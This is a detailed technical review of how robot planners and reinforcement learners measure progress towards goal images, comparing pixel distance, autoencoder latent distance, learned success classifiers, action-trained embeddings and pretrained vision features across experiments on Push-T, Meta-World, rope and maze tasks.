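Nair and colleagues compared reward functions while keeping the rest of their system fixed. On a simulated task in which a Sawyer arm pushes a small puck, the policy learned faster with latent distance than with pixel mean squared error. Across three simulated tasks, latent distance matched or outperformed the alternatives.

The pixel reward was at a disadvantage in this comparison. Many practice goals existed only as embeddings, so the software had to decode them into images before it could compute a pixel error. The reward then compared a real camera image with a reconstruction. If the decoder blurred the puck or left it out, the pixel reward had a poor goal image, whereas a person's photograph would have shown the puck clearly. The latent reward didn't need this decoding step. The pixel error was also squared, while the latent distance was not.

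The test measured how far both the arm and the puck ended up from their goals, so a better score can come partly from more accurate arm placement. The experiment supports latent distance as the better choice within this system, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from a smoother measure of the puck's position.

The physical pushing experiment shows a much larger difference. After about 25,000 samples, the puck finished an average of 4.5 centimetres from its goal over 15 runs, compared with 14.9 centimetres for a system that used pixel error. The standard deviations were 2.5 and 5.4 centimetres, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison system also lacked imagined goals, and its policy took raw images as input, so it had to learn to interpret them while learning to push. The 10-centimetre gap therefore can't be attributed to the reward alone.

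Nair and colleagues adapted a 2010 method that used a plain autoencoder and gave it latent distance as its reward. It did poorly in the simulated tests. They argue that distances in a plain autoencoder have no probabilistic meaning, because training doesn't make them reflect how likely one embedding is given another. The adapted method also differed from theirs in other ways, so its poor results don't show how much the VAE's noise and penalty mattered.

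### Mixed results in later systems

In 2019, Lin and colleagues compared their exact-match reward with rewards from a plain autoencoder and a VAE. Both networks trained alongside the policy on colour and depth images. The simulated tasks were to move a two-joint arm, move a Fetch robot's gripper, and push a rope into a given position with three pushes. Neither autoencoder reward led to reasonable accuracy on the rope, although the exact-match and true-state rewards did. The researchers think the learner exploited errors in the learned rewards. They used only two random seeds. An embedding trained for reconstruction also failed to give a reliable reward in Warde-Farley and colleagues' Atari tests.

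*GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) reports a more favourable result. A vision-language model compares images from the robot's attempts and judges which is closer to completing a written instruction. The best-rated image becomes the goal, and the reward is the negative distance to it in a 16-dimensional VAE embedding. As the robot improves, better images replace the old goal. Average success across two classic control tasks and five Meta-World tasks was about 95 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent for the next best method that used a language instruction. On drawer opening, the policy outperformed one trained with the simulator's own reward.

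The goals in *GoalLadder* suit latent distance because they come from the robot's own attempts. They show arm poses it can reach, and the best image so far may be only slightly ahead of what the policy can already do. The system has no version with pixel distance, so the results don't show whether the VAE was necessary. Zakharov and Whiteson acknowledge that visual similarity may be a poor measure of progress in some settings.

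VAE distances can also help a robot match its current situation to a recorded demonstration. *Geometry-aware Policy Imitation* (2025) uses them on Push-T to pick the demonstration closest to the current image, which the system then follows. The average return was about 0.85 with Euclidean distance and 0.88 with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two embeddings. The system added the pusher's position to the VAE's output, so the image embedding did not have to supply it. Finding a close match among many demonstrations is also easier than measuring progress towards one distant goal.

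Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, tested embeddings on about 60,000 recordings of a real WidowX arm. They trained the same kind of prediction model with six embeddings, three from autoencoders built to reproduce pixels and three from vision networks pretrained with other objectives. For one test, they took an image from four steps later in a recording as the goal. They then used the cross-entropy method to search for the actions whose predicted embedding came closest to the goal's, and measured how far these actions were from the recorded ones.

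The error was 0.54 to 0.66 with the autoencoders and 0.42 to 0.52 with the unmodified features of the pretrained networks. With a larger prediction model, the standard VAE produced some of the best-looking images, but its single-step error was still higher than that of the pretrained networks. The embedding affects both the prediction and the distance in this test, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the distance. It does show that image accuracy is a poor guide to how well an embedding supports planning.

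### A classifier from five success images

In *Few-Shot Goal Inference*, Xie and colleagues replaced the distance with a classifier, a network that estimates the probability that an image shows a finished task. A classifier usually needs many labelled successes and failures for each task, but theirs needed only five images of success for a new task because they had already trained it on other tasks.

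This is meta-learning, which trains a network to learn new tasks quickly. Let $f_\theta(o)$ be the estimated probability of success for image $o$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable values. For each practice task, the software takes several success images and adjusts the classifier with a small step:

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\sum_n L\left(1,f_\theta(o_n)\right).$$

Here $L$ penalises a wrong estimate and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The software then tests the adjusted classifier on other images of the same task, including failures, and changes the starting values $\theta$ to reduce its errors. After many practice tasks, one such step from $\theta$ produces a useful classifier for a new task.

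The network learns which differences matter from the failures in the practice tasks. For object arrangement, Xie and colleagues used 122 tasks with about 25 successes and 45 failures each. They placed the arm at random in every image and added distractors to about a third of them. A classifier that accepted images based on the arm's pose would therefore make many mistakes during practice.

The reward is the classifier's estimated probability if that probability exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. This reduces false positives but creates another flat region below the threshold.

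#### Arranging unfamiliar objects

On a real Sawyer arm, the classifier scored a video-prediction model's predictions. The researchers ran 20 tasks with 10 pairs of objects, none of which had appeared in the classifier's training images. They tested arrangement without distractors, arrangement with unfamiliar distractors, and two arrangements in sequence. For the sequence, the planner used the first goal's classifier until it detected success, then switched to the second goal's classifier. This let the robot arrange three objects.

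On average, the planner succeeded substantially more often with the classifier than with pixel distance or a spatial autoencoder, which represents an image by the positions of learned feature points. Xie and colleagues estimated that the planner could have completed at least 85 per cent of the single tasks with a suitable score. Unfamiliar distractors were the most common cause of failure.

They also show plans made with the other two scores. In both examples, the planner moved the arm towards its pose in a success image and ignored the objects. The spatial autoencoder represented the image as positions, so a flat region in colour differences can't fully explain its failure. It had no information about which positions were relevant to the task.

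#### Rope and navigation

The rope experiment used a simulated string of pearls and 30 test tasks, each with five success images. The rope's colour and position on the table could vary, but only its shape mattered, so the researchers aligned the centres of the final and goal ropes before measuring the average distance between matching pearls.

For navigation, a policy had to find a particular object in the 3D game environment VizDoom. Xie and colleagues ran five trials on each of nine tasks, and a person judged whether the robot had reached a view with the object in the lower third of the image. The objects had appeared in training, but in different combinations.

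| Reward | Median rope distance (middle half of tasks) | Navigation success |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0.54 (0.34–0.70) | 33.0% |
| Autoencoder distance | 0.59 (0.50–0.69) | 44.0% |
| Classifier from five images | 0.27 (0.18–0.34) | 77.8% |
| True-state reward | 0.16 (0.13–0.23) | not tested |

Autoencoder distance did slightly worse than pixel distance on the rope task and somewhat better in navigation. Neither difference is reliable, because the rope ranges overlap heavily and the navigation gap is only about five of 45 trials. The classifier's lead over both distances is much larger.

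Part of the classifier's lead comes from how success was defined. Pixel and autoencoder distances to the nearest success image give a higher reward when the rope matches that image's colour and place on the table, although neither mattered for success. The classifier's practice tasks had varied both, so it could learn to ignore them. This problem affected both distances alike, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing either with the classifier. Xie and colleagues note that the clean simulated images with a fixed background favoured pixel distance, and they don't expect pixel distance's rope results to carry over to real scenes.

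The autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier, but without the labels that separated success from failure. Its training rewarded it for reproducing everything in proportion to its effect on the pixels. A learned embedding is therefore better than raw pixels only if its training favors both keeping information about the object and making distances follow the object's progress. These requirements are separate, because *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) found that embeddings from networks trained without reconstruction can contain accurate object positions even when the distances between them reflect those positions poorly.

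### Success classifiers in 2026

Robot learning systems still use classifiers as rewards, although some now train a separate one for each task. *PAKT* (2026) trains one for each of four assembly tasks, including inserting a peg and a memory module, because success looks so different in each. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier's estimate exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. *WoVR+* (2026) trains classifiers on images from a head camera and two wrist cameras. It labels every image from the first success onwards as positive, and all earlier images and those from failed attempts as negative. Both systems need more labelled images for a new task than the five that Xie and colleagues used.

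Large vision-language models may remove the need for task-specific labels. *RoboReward* (2026) evaluated 22 of them as general reward functions that score an attempt when it ends. *TOPReward* (2026) computes a success score from the probabilities that such a model assigns to its possible answers. In a test of how well this score ranked 150 successful robot attempts above 129 failed ones, it achieved 0.965, where 1 means every success ranks above every failure and 0.5 is chance. A network trained to detect success achieved 0.930.

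Accurate detection did not produce a strong policy in *TOPReward*'s real-robot tests. When the training demonstrations were weighted by its scores, the result for placing a toy car in a box rose from 2 to 3 out of 10, and for stacking two cubes from 1 to 2.33. Using the same score inside a visual planner would also take a lot of compute, because a large model would have to judge a predicted video for every candidate action sequence.

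## Embeddings trained on actions and reachability

A system can train an embedding on the robot's recorded actions as well as its images, so that the embedding keeps what the actions change rather than everything needed to reconstruct the image. The positions of the arm and of anything it pushed give information about what the robot did, while a poster on the wall or the shadow of a cloud does not. Latent distance might then measure progress without anyone labelling the cup. DISCERN had a similar aim, but the methods below learn from the actions directly.

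### Inverse models

A forward model predicts what an action will do. An inverse model works backwards and predicts the action from the images before and after it. An encoder $f$ turns both images into embeddings, and a second network $h$ estimates the action $a_t$ from them. Training minimises

$$L=\left\|h\big(f(o_t),f(o_{t+1})\big)-a_t\right\|^2 .$$

If the encoder gave every image the same embedding, $h$ could at best guess the average action. It can do better only if the embedding contains something that changes with the action.

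Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, show the effect in a simple scene where one dot moves as the actions command and another moves at random. They trained an inverse model together with a forward model that predicts the next embedding. The embedding had 64 numbers but varied in only two directions, which matched the two in which the controlled dot could move. The embedding left out the random dot because it gave no information about the action and the forward model couldn't predict it. In a similar test, the actions could move a triangle but not turn it. A decoder trained afterwards drew the triangle as a blur averaged over all orientations.

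This filtering also helps on larger tasks. In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) added two coloured rectangles that slide along the edge of the image without covering the task. All three systems in the table were trained on images with such rectangles. The paper's own system splits the embedding into two parts. An inverse model must recover the action from the first part, while training removes information about the action from the second. The planner uses only the first part.

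| Simulated task | LeWorldModel, no inverse model | Inverse model on the whole embedding | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a thin two-jointed arm | 7% | 10% | 48% |
| Push-T | 1% | 86% | 87% |
| Moving between two rooms | 33% | 98% | 95% |
| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 42% | 84% | 85% |

With 64 rectangles on Push-T, the ordinary inverse model fell to 27 per cent and CF-JEPA fell to 57 per cent. The division reduces performance on clean images, where CF-JEPA reached 78 per cent on Push-T and LeWorldModel reached 96 per cent.

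The cube task is weaker evidence than it appears because its commands set the gripper's position directly, so the planner needs the target position but not the arm's current position. Byrd and colleagues found that success stayed the same when they covered the entire scene or turned the camera away from the robot. Ivashkov and colleagues report their largest planning gain on this task, 84 per cent against 59 per cent for LeWorldModel's training method. That gain may come more from a better embedding of the goal image than from a better representation of the cube's progress.

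Recovering single actions also doesn't ensure that long distances in the embedding are meaningful. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) describes an inverse model that recovered the action between neighbouring embeddings almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.993) but planned poorly when following a straight line from the current embedding to a distant goal. Points on that line need not correspond to any scene the robot can pass through.

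### Universal planning networks

Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Planning Networks*, made planning part of the training. Their network receives a current image and a goal image, and starts from a random sequence of actions $a$. A forward model predicts the embedding $\hat x(a)$ in which that sequence would end. The planner then improves the actions by gradient descent:

$$a\leftarrow a-\alpha\nabla_a\left\|\hat x(a)-f(o_g)\right\|^2 .$$

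Here $f(o_g)$ is the embedding of the goal image and $\alpha$ is the step size. After a fixed number of planning steps, training compares the plan with the actions of a demonstrator who reached the same goal. It then adjusts the encoder and the forward model to reduce the difference, by backpropagating through all the planning steps.

This shapes the distance itself. A flat region would leave the random plan unchanged, so the plan would not match the demonstration. An embedding that sent the arm straight through an obstacle would also produce the wrong actions.

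The learned distance took obstacles into account. For a simulated jointed arm, the latent distance was larger for some nearby positions on the far side of an obstacle than for positions further away with a clear path. Mylonas and Spyropoulos's task with a ball in two rooms needed this kind of distance. When Srinivas and colleagues used the latent distance as a reward for reinforcement learning on a difficult obstacle layout, the arm reached about 70 per cent of its goals, more than the demonstrator did and well above the result with a VAE embedding. With features from two ordinary imitation policies, the arm reached almost none of its goals.

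The embedding could also provide rewards for a robot it was not trained on. Srinivas and colleagues trained it on a point that moved around obstacles, varying how the point looked so that the encoder would learn to ignore its appearance. With the resulting reward, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk around the same kind of obstacles.

Their last manipulation test most resembles the case of the cup on the table. They trained on recordings of a simulated seven-jointed arm poking at objects, then used the embedding to reward pushing a target object to its destination with a distractor present. The success rate approached that of a hand-designed reward computed from the true positions. The embedding had therefore kept information about the object as well as the arm, at least when the arm touched objects often in the recordings. They call rewards based purely on pixel error meaningless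 but don't include one in their comparisons.

### Random movement as its own demonstration

Demonstrations take a lot of work to collect on a real robot. In *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks*, Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues (2019) avoid them by observing that any sequence of actions, even a random one, is a correct way to reach the image it ends on. A robot can therefore move at random for a day, and each stretch of the recording can serve as a demonstration of how to reach its last image.

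Random data creates a new difficulty, because many different sequences end in the same image. Suppose half the recordings pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A network trained to minimise the squared error would predict the average, which runs into the obstacle. The distributional version gives the planner a random number or set of numbers $z_t$ for each time step, so that different draws can produce different routes. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers instead of the actions, and a small decoder turns the result into actions. Training minimises

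$$-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\log p(a\mid z,o_{\text{start}},o_{\text{end}})\right]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid a)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards the planner for assigning high probability to the recorded actions $a$. During training, a helper network $q$ takes those actions as input and outputs a distribution over values of $z$ that would produce them. The second term keeps this distribution close to a standard Gaussian $p(z)$, because the planner has to sample $z$ from $p(z)$ when no recorded actions are available. The constant $\beta$, here 0.5, balances the two terms.

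A plan from this network reaches the goal as slowly as the random recordings did, so Yu and colleagues keep only the encoder. Their reward uses its latent space, becoming more negative as the distance from the goal image grows, and ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward finds a faster way to the goal.

### Five tasks, four distances

Yu and colleagues compared this reward with distances computed using an inverse model, a VAE and raw pixels. They trained the three learned embeddings on the same recordings in each task and used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm throughout.

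| Task | Distributional planning network | Inverse model | VAE | Pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, simulated | Reached the goal | Close, less accurate | Close, less accurate | Struggled |
| Shaping a rope, simulated | Reached the shapes | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Pushing with a distractor, simulated | Reached the goal | Partly succeeded | Little progress | Not tested |
| Reaching, real robot | Succeeded | About as good | Much worse | Not tested |
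| Pushing with a distractor, real robot | Reached the goal | Middle of the table at best | Not tested | Not tested |

In a simulated reaching task, a two-jointed arm had to touch a coloured block in ten different places. Only the arm moved, so an embedding that recorded only the arm was good enough.

In the rope task, a gripper had to bend a string of seven pearls into the shape in a goal image, for four different shapes. Of the four rewards, only the one from the distributional planning network led to useful learning, and with it the pearls finished about 0.05 centimetres from their places on average. Yu and colleagues then plotted each latent distance during the attempts. The inverse model's and the VAE's distances fell to about zero once the gripper reached its position in the goal image, although it had not touched the rope, whereas the distributional planning network's distance fell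 only when the rope took the right shape.

The two embeddings retained almost no information about the rope, which is worse than giving it too little weight. Pixel distance can't make quite the same mistake, because an untouched rope always leaves some difference in colour between the current image and the goal, but it failed too.

The inverse model was at a disadvantage on the rope task because Yu and colleagues trained it only on neighbouring images, whereas they trained the distributional planning network on sequences of several actions. Over one step, the whole action can be inferred from the gripper's movement. Over several steps, the gripper's final position isn't enough to determine its route, but the rope's displacement provides some information about it. Training on longer sequences therefore encourages the encoder to retain information about the rope. The comparison doesn't show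 how much of the planning network's advantage came from these longer sequences.

In the simulated pushing task, the inverse model predicted several actions at once. The scene contained a vase, a strainer and a marble-textured table. The robot completed only part of the task with the inverse model's reward, and made little progress with the VAE's. The policies in this task also received the embedding of the current image as input, so a poor embedding could harm both the policy's input and its reward.

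Yu and colleagues dropped pixel distance after the first two simulated tasks because it had done badly in both, so they never tested it on their real robot, a Fetch arm with a camera facing it.

In the reaching test on a real robot, the arm moved at random above a table for about 28 hours to collect 5,000 recordings. Learning to reach each of two goals then took about three hours. As in simulation, the inverse model did about as well as the distributional planning network. The VAE did considerably worse, possibly because of small changes in lighting and camera angle.

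In the pushing task on a real robot, the robot had to move one of two stuffed animals to the front of the table. It succeeded with the distributional planning network, but with the inverse model it pushed the animal halfway at best, because the latent distance was already small in the early images and rewarded the robot for doing nothing. The researchers ran each trained policy only three times per task, so the result illustrates a plausible failure but doesn't give a reliable success rate.

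### Predicting the difference from the goal

A planner can also go wrong because its prediction model spends effort on the wrong parts of the scene. Nair, Savarese and Finn (2020), in *Goal-Aware Prediction*, start from the question of which prediction errors matter. (The first author is Suraj Nair, not the Ashvin Nair of the imagined-goals reward.) Suppose a planner compares several plans, and the best has a true cost of $c_1$. They prove that the planner will choose a plan within $\epsilon$ of the best if the error in the best plan's predicted cost is below $\epsilon$, and the error for every plan $i$ that is worse by more than $\epsilon$ satisfies

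$$|\hat c_i-c_i|<(c_i-c_1)-\epsilon .$$

If the best plan has a cost of 2 and $\epsilon$ is 1, the model's error must be less than 1 for that plan but can be almost 17 for a plan with a cost of 20. Accuracy matters most for good plans, but ordinary training optimizes it over all plans.

Their model therefore predicts the goal image minus the future image, instead of the future image. An encoder turns the current and goal images into one joint embedding, a forward model predicts how an action changes it, and a decoder reconstructs the difference between the images. Anything that already matches the goal subtracts to zero, so the model does not have to represent it. The difference also shrinks as the robot approaches the goal, so the most important predictions are the easiest. For training, the software uses the last image of each recorded stretch as the goal.

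The planner uses the cross-entropy method and compares each predicted embedding with the embedding of the goal image paired with itself, which represents no remaining difference. It sums the squared distances over 15 steps.

The tests used a simulated arm with three blocks, and a door with distractors nearby. Over 1,000 random action sequences, the goal-aware model had the highest average prediction error of any model tested, but on the ten best sequences it had by far the lowest. In 200 trials per task, it succeeded most often at pushing one block, pushing two blocks, closing the door and opening it. The gain was 10 to 20 percentage points on three of the four tasks. The other methods tested included a planner with an inverse-model embedding and the imagined-goals method of 2018.

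On recordings from real robots, Nair and colleagues measured only prediction error. Giving the model the goal image lowered this error, but once the model had the goal, predicting the difference was no better than predicting the full image. Real robots may therefore benefit more from knowing the goal than from predicting the difference.

Pixel distance squares this same difference, so an arm out of its goal pose can dominate the training error too. Nair and colleagues also expect changing light and moving distractors to cause problems. The model's main strength creates another risk. In one example, the arm hit blocks that were already in place, and the model didn't predict that they would move. A planner relying on such predictions wouldn't penalize knocking over a second cup on the way to the first.

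### Matching the picture or counting the steps

*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) compared two rewards in a system called LEXA, keeping the rest of the system the same. LEXA learns a world model, a network that predicts how its embedding of the scene will change, and trains policies on imagined sequences instead of real movements. One policy looks for unfamiliar situations, and another practises reaching images that the robot has already seen.

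Their simpler reward is the cosine similarity between the current and goal embeddings. The world model learns partly by reconstructing images, so the embedding represents both the robot and the objects. The robot can quickly match its pose to the one in the goal image, and the researchers report that policies trained this way tend to focus on the pose and ignore the objects.

The other reward uses a network that estimates how many steps separate two images. It learns from pairs taken from the same imagined sequence and from pairs taken from different sequences, which count as the maximum distance apart.

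| Simulated setting | Cosine similarity | Estimated steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen with several objects | 6.0% | 37.5% |
| Two blocks and two bins | 45.8% | 69.4% |
| Four-legged robot, body poses | 56.1% | 31.4% |
| Walking robot, body poses | 73.1% | 36.7% |

Matching the whole embedding works better when the goal is a body pose, where everything that matters in the picture belongs to the robot. Counting steps works better when the goal involves objects, and the gap is largest in the kitchen, where the light switch and some other objects are small. In the task with bins, most of the difference came from goals that involved both blocks.

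Measuring distance in time steps can help because the number of steps left can fall even while pixel distance rises. Suppose the arm starts in its goal pose but the cup is out of place. The arm needs 10 steps to reach the cup, 5 to push it into place and 10 to return, so the goal is 25 steps away. During the first 10 steps, pixel distance would rise as the arm leaves its goal pose, but the number of steps left falls to 15. Pushing the cup into place reduces it to 10, and it keeps falling as the arm returns.

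This is the true number of steps. LEXA only estimates it, and the estimate depends on what its policies do. If they rarely move the cup, the estimator gets few examples of how long moving it takes. This is why LEXA's separate exploring policy matters. Without it, the system failed to discover the more interesting tasks with the blocks. The comparison also had no pixel reward, so it doesn't show how much either measure improves on raw colours.

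### The arm is controllable too

An embedding that keeps only what the robot controls discards the poster and the cloud's shadow, but it keeps the arm, which is the most controllable thing in the picture. The arm responds to every command, whereas the cup moves only during contact. Even while the robot is pushing the cup, the arm's movement is usually enough to infer the action, so an inverse model can ignore the cup and lose almost no accuracy.

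Large models trained on much more data show the same pattern. *Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining* (2026) maps which parts of the image a general inverse model relies on, and they are consistently on the robot's arm, or on the person's arm in videos of people. Focusing on the arm makes sense for recovering actions, but not for judging whether the cup has arrived.

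On Push-T, Ivashkov and colleagues tried to predict true positions from the embeddings with a linear formula. Their inverse model and LeWorldModel's training method gave the following $R^2$ values.

| Quantity | Inverse model | LeWorldModel's method |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the pusher | 0.993 | 0.954 |
| Position of the block | 0.946 | 0.973 |
| Orientation of the block | 0.664 | 0.931 |

Training the embedding on actions made the pusher's position easier to recover but the block's orientation harder. A small neural network could recover more of the orientation, with an $R^2$ of 0.882, so the embedding had not lost it entirely. The two methods planned about equally well on this task. On the cube task, the inverse model gave the cube's position almost perfectly, so training on actions doesn't always make information about the object harder to recover.

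Dividing the embedding into controllable and uncontrollable parts doesn't resolve this either. Byrd and colleagues explicitly count the arm as controllable. On clean Push-T images, which contain nothing uncontrollable, they suspect that training put useful information in the uncontrollable part, where the planner didn't use it. When they added the moving rectangles, the controllable part encoded the block's position and angle more accurately, and planning improved from 78 to 87 per cent.

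The distance can still give the object too little weight. Sakib and colleagues could read the object's position from the features, even though a small hand movement changed the distance between those features more than progress on the task did. They also found that, on Push-T, LeWorldModel's latent distance correctly ranked two moves by the block's progress towards its goal 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

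An embedding can't learn from actions alone that the person cares about the cup and not the gripper. Recordings with frequent contact, such as the pokes, make an embedding more likely to retain information about the cup, and estimates of time can reduce the advantage of matching only the arm's pose. To exclude the arm, a system needs other information about which pixels belong to the robot, such as the joint angles and 3D model used in the robot-aware cost.

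## Features of pretrained vision models

Many current planners take their embeddings from a vision network that other researchers have trained on a very large collection of photographs or videos. The designers freeze this network, leaving its internal values unchanged, and train only a model that predicts how its outputs, called features, will change. The planner then minimizes a distance between features instead of between colours.

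A feature distance can fail in two ways. It may measure visual similarity badly, for example by giving a small error in the arm's pose more weight than a misplaced cup. It may also measure similarity well when similarity is a poor measure of progress, as when a ball is just across a wall from its target. Better features can help with the first problem but not much with the second, because the scene already looks like the goal image.

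### How the planners work

DINO-WM is the usual example. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, describe the version for Push-T. The frozen network DINOv2 divides a 224 × 224 image into 16 × 16 patches and outputs 384 numbers for each one. A prediction model takes the current features and a planned sequence of actions $a$, and outputs the features that should follow. The cross-entropy method then searches for the sequence with the lowest cost

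$$c(a)=\overline{\lVert \hat z(a)-z_g\rVert^2}+0.1\;\overline{\lVert \hat s(a)-s_g\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\hat z(a)$ and $z_g$ are the predicted features and the goal image's features, and $\hat s(a)$ and $s_g$ are the robot's predicted and intended positions. The bars stand for averages over all the numbers. On Meta-World the position term was only about 0.002 per cent of the cost, so the image features determined the ranking. JEPA-WM, a related planner, uses the same cost with a different prediction model. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design that learns by predicting embeddings instead of pixels.

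Features should tolerate changes in lighting and fine texture better than pixels do. DINOv2 was trained to give similar outputs for differently cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of the same photograph, so a slightly brighter room should change its features little. Each patch feature also summarises 196 pixels, so shifting a wood grain by one pixel should have little effect. But none of the recent planning studies isolates this benefit. DINO-WM succeeded less often when the background had a strong colour gradient, but that test covered the whole planner, including a prediction model that had not been trained on such a background.

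Area still affects the cost, but it is now measured in patches. Suppose each patch in the worked example is 8 pixels wide, and its features change by a fixed amount whenever an object or the arm replaces bare table. A misplaced object that fits inside one patch then changes two patches. The arm covers at least part of nine patches, so it changes 18 when its current and goal positions share no patches. The object's contrast no longer affects the cost, but the arm still contributes nine times as much as the object. The flat region can also return, because the object changes two patches whether it is near its destination or far away.

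Real features are less tidy because the network mixes information between patches. Sakib and colleagues found that patches showing the robot filled about half the picture in Meta-World images but contributed 72 to 79 per cent of the squared feature distance. On average, a robot patch therefore counted roughly three times as much as any other patch. They also found that an error in the hand's position counted about 2 to 14 times as much as an error in the object's position with DINOv2, V-JEPA 2 and SigLIP (a network trained to match images with captions), a ratio generally lower than with raw pixels. With CLIP, another image-and-caption network, the two errors counted equally on a plate-sliding task, but the hand error counted up to 16 times as much on other tasks.

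From the same DINOv2 features, a linear formula could still locate the object to within 0.14 to 0.77 of the margin for success.

### When similar scenes are many actions apart

One way to separate the two faults is to remove every error in measuring similarity and see whether planning still fails. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, did this on 16 Meta-World tasks by replacing the prediction model with the real simulator and the feature distance with the true distances of the hand and the objects from their target positions. The planner looked five control steps ahead and chose the actions that came closest to the target.

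It succeeded in 92 per cent of trials with targets five steps ahead and 41 per cent with targets twenty steps ahead, although the predictions and measurements were perfect in both cases. Grasping can require a detour, and good and poor action sequences can end about equally far from a distant target.

A planner that used learned predictions and features from V-JEPA 2.1, a network pretrained on video, scored 76 per cent on the near targets and 40 per cent on the far ones. Better features or predictions could therefore help with near targets but would have added almost nothing at twenty steps.

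Alrasheed and colleagues also measured how far ahead a feature cost gives useful guidance. They compared the cost of the next five steps of an expert demonstration with the costs of 100 random alternatives. They counted the cost as reliable if, on average, no more than 10 of the 100 alternatives had a lower cost than the expert's actions. With five frozen networks, including DINOv2, the cost was reliable for targets up to five or ten steps away, but the expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks. A prediction model 81 times larger predicted better but did not extend the range, and neither did a different distance formula.

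Looking further ahead did extend it to at least twenty steps. The table shows the effect on complete tasks, all using V-JEPA 2.1 features.

| Target | Steps predicted | Replanning from new images | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final goal image | 5 | No | 23% |
| Final goal image | 5 | Yes | 30% |
| Final goal image, same computation | 30 | Yes | 47% |
| Final goal image, six times the computation | 30 | Yes | 52% |
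| Subgoal images five steps ahead | 5 | Yes | 76% |

The subgoals came from an expert's solution to the same episode, which a robot would not normally have. The last row therefore shows how well the planner can use near targets, but not how it would find them.

Sakib and colleagues also searched training recordings for near targets in mazes, as they did on Push-T. In one simulated maze with goals 200 steps away, this raised LeWorldModel's success rate from 13 to 85 per cent. Planning for the distant goal instead, with twice the planning horizon and more than three times the samples, reached only 28 per cent. Near targets also raised DINO-WM's success rate in a two-room environment from 70 to 95 per cent.

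### Pixels and features in the same ranking test

None of these studies directly compares pixel distance, a feature distance and a perceptual metric by running the same planner with each. A perceptual metric is a network-based score adjusted to match people's judgements of similarity. The closest comparison is a ranking test by Sakib and colleagues, which covers raw pixels and five kinds of features. It doesn't include a perceptual metric or use pixel distance for control.

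The test uses a recorded position in a maze and two neighbouring positions, one of which is closer to the goal along the corridors. A distance passes if it is lower for the closer position. The researchers repeated the test for 200 goals in each of two environments, using the same images for all six representations. They measured the route to the goal in hops, each no longer than a typical move of five simulator steps.

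| Environment | Correct at one hop | Correct at six hops |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized maze | 85–98% | 52–65% |
| Two rooms | 88–99% | 50–57% |

The ranges cover raw pixels, DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP, V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel. By six hops, every representation had lost most of its information about direction, scoring close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a larger maze, training LeWorldModel for longer, ten rounds in total, raised its score at six hops only from 55 to 57 per cent, still below the 59 per cent for raw pixels.

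Sakib and colleagues conclude that the short range comes from comparing whole images across walls, whatever the representation. The simulator experiment fits that conclusion, but the pixel result could also come from a lack of overlap. A small figure in a maze soon stops overlapping its goal position, and pixel distance then goes flat even in an open room. The test does not show how much the walls and the lack of overlap each contribute to the pixel decline.

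Mylonas and Spyropoulos mapped where feature distance is misleading. They placed a simulated ball in every legal position, rendered an image of each, and computed its feature distance from a fixed goal image. Because every image was rendered rather than predicted, prediction errors couldn't affect the maps. They compared the feature distances with the length of the shortest path to the goal that doesn't pass through walls.

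The feature distance was often a good guide close to the goal. Further away, it could be low on the wrong side of a wall, or fail to decrease as the ball approached the only doorway. This happened with both DINOv2 and I-JEPA, a network trained to predict the features of hidden parts of photographs.

The researchers measured this for I-JEPA in 16 combinations of goal and wall layout. In 71.9 per cent of the pairs of positions they compared, the position with the shorter path to the goal had the lower feature distance. For positions across the wall from the goal, the figure was 48.5 per cent, no better than guessing. Near the doorway, 39.2 per cent of the steps that shortened the path increased the feature distance.

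Accurate predictions don't solve this problem. Singh examined a LeWorldModel planner that reached 94 per cent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 per cent of goals 100 steps away. Among three versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions reached distant goals most often. LeWorldModel trains its own embedding, so this weakness is not specific to frozen pretrained features.

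### Weak search or a wrong score

A planner can also fail because its search never tried a good sequence of actions, even though the cost would have ranked that sequence first. Jia and colleagues call this a search failure. In a scoring failure, the planner tried a sequence whose cost was at least as low as that of a sequence that would have worked. To tell the two apart, they took each goal from a recorded demonstration, so that the recorded actions were a known solution, and calculated the planner's cost for those actions.

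Most failures on Push-T were search failures, in which the known solution had a lower cost than any action sequence the planner tried. This was true of 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of JEPA-WM's 28, with 96 episodes per model. Each goal was 30 simulator steps away, and the planner scored 9,000 action sequences per attempt. When the researchers kept the same cost function but replaced a third of the first batch of random samples with short pieces of demonstrations, successes rose from 62 to 80 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 79 with JEPA-WM.

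The result on Meta-World was the opposite. On 112 tasks, DINO-WM failed 67 times and JEPA-WM 85 times, and none of these was a search failure. But the feature distance itself did not cause the failures. Jia and colleagues executed the DINO-WM plans, encoded the images the simulator produced, and applied the same distance formula to them. This distance separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.54 when the formula was applied to the predicted features.

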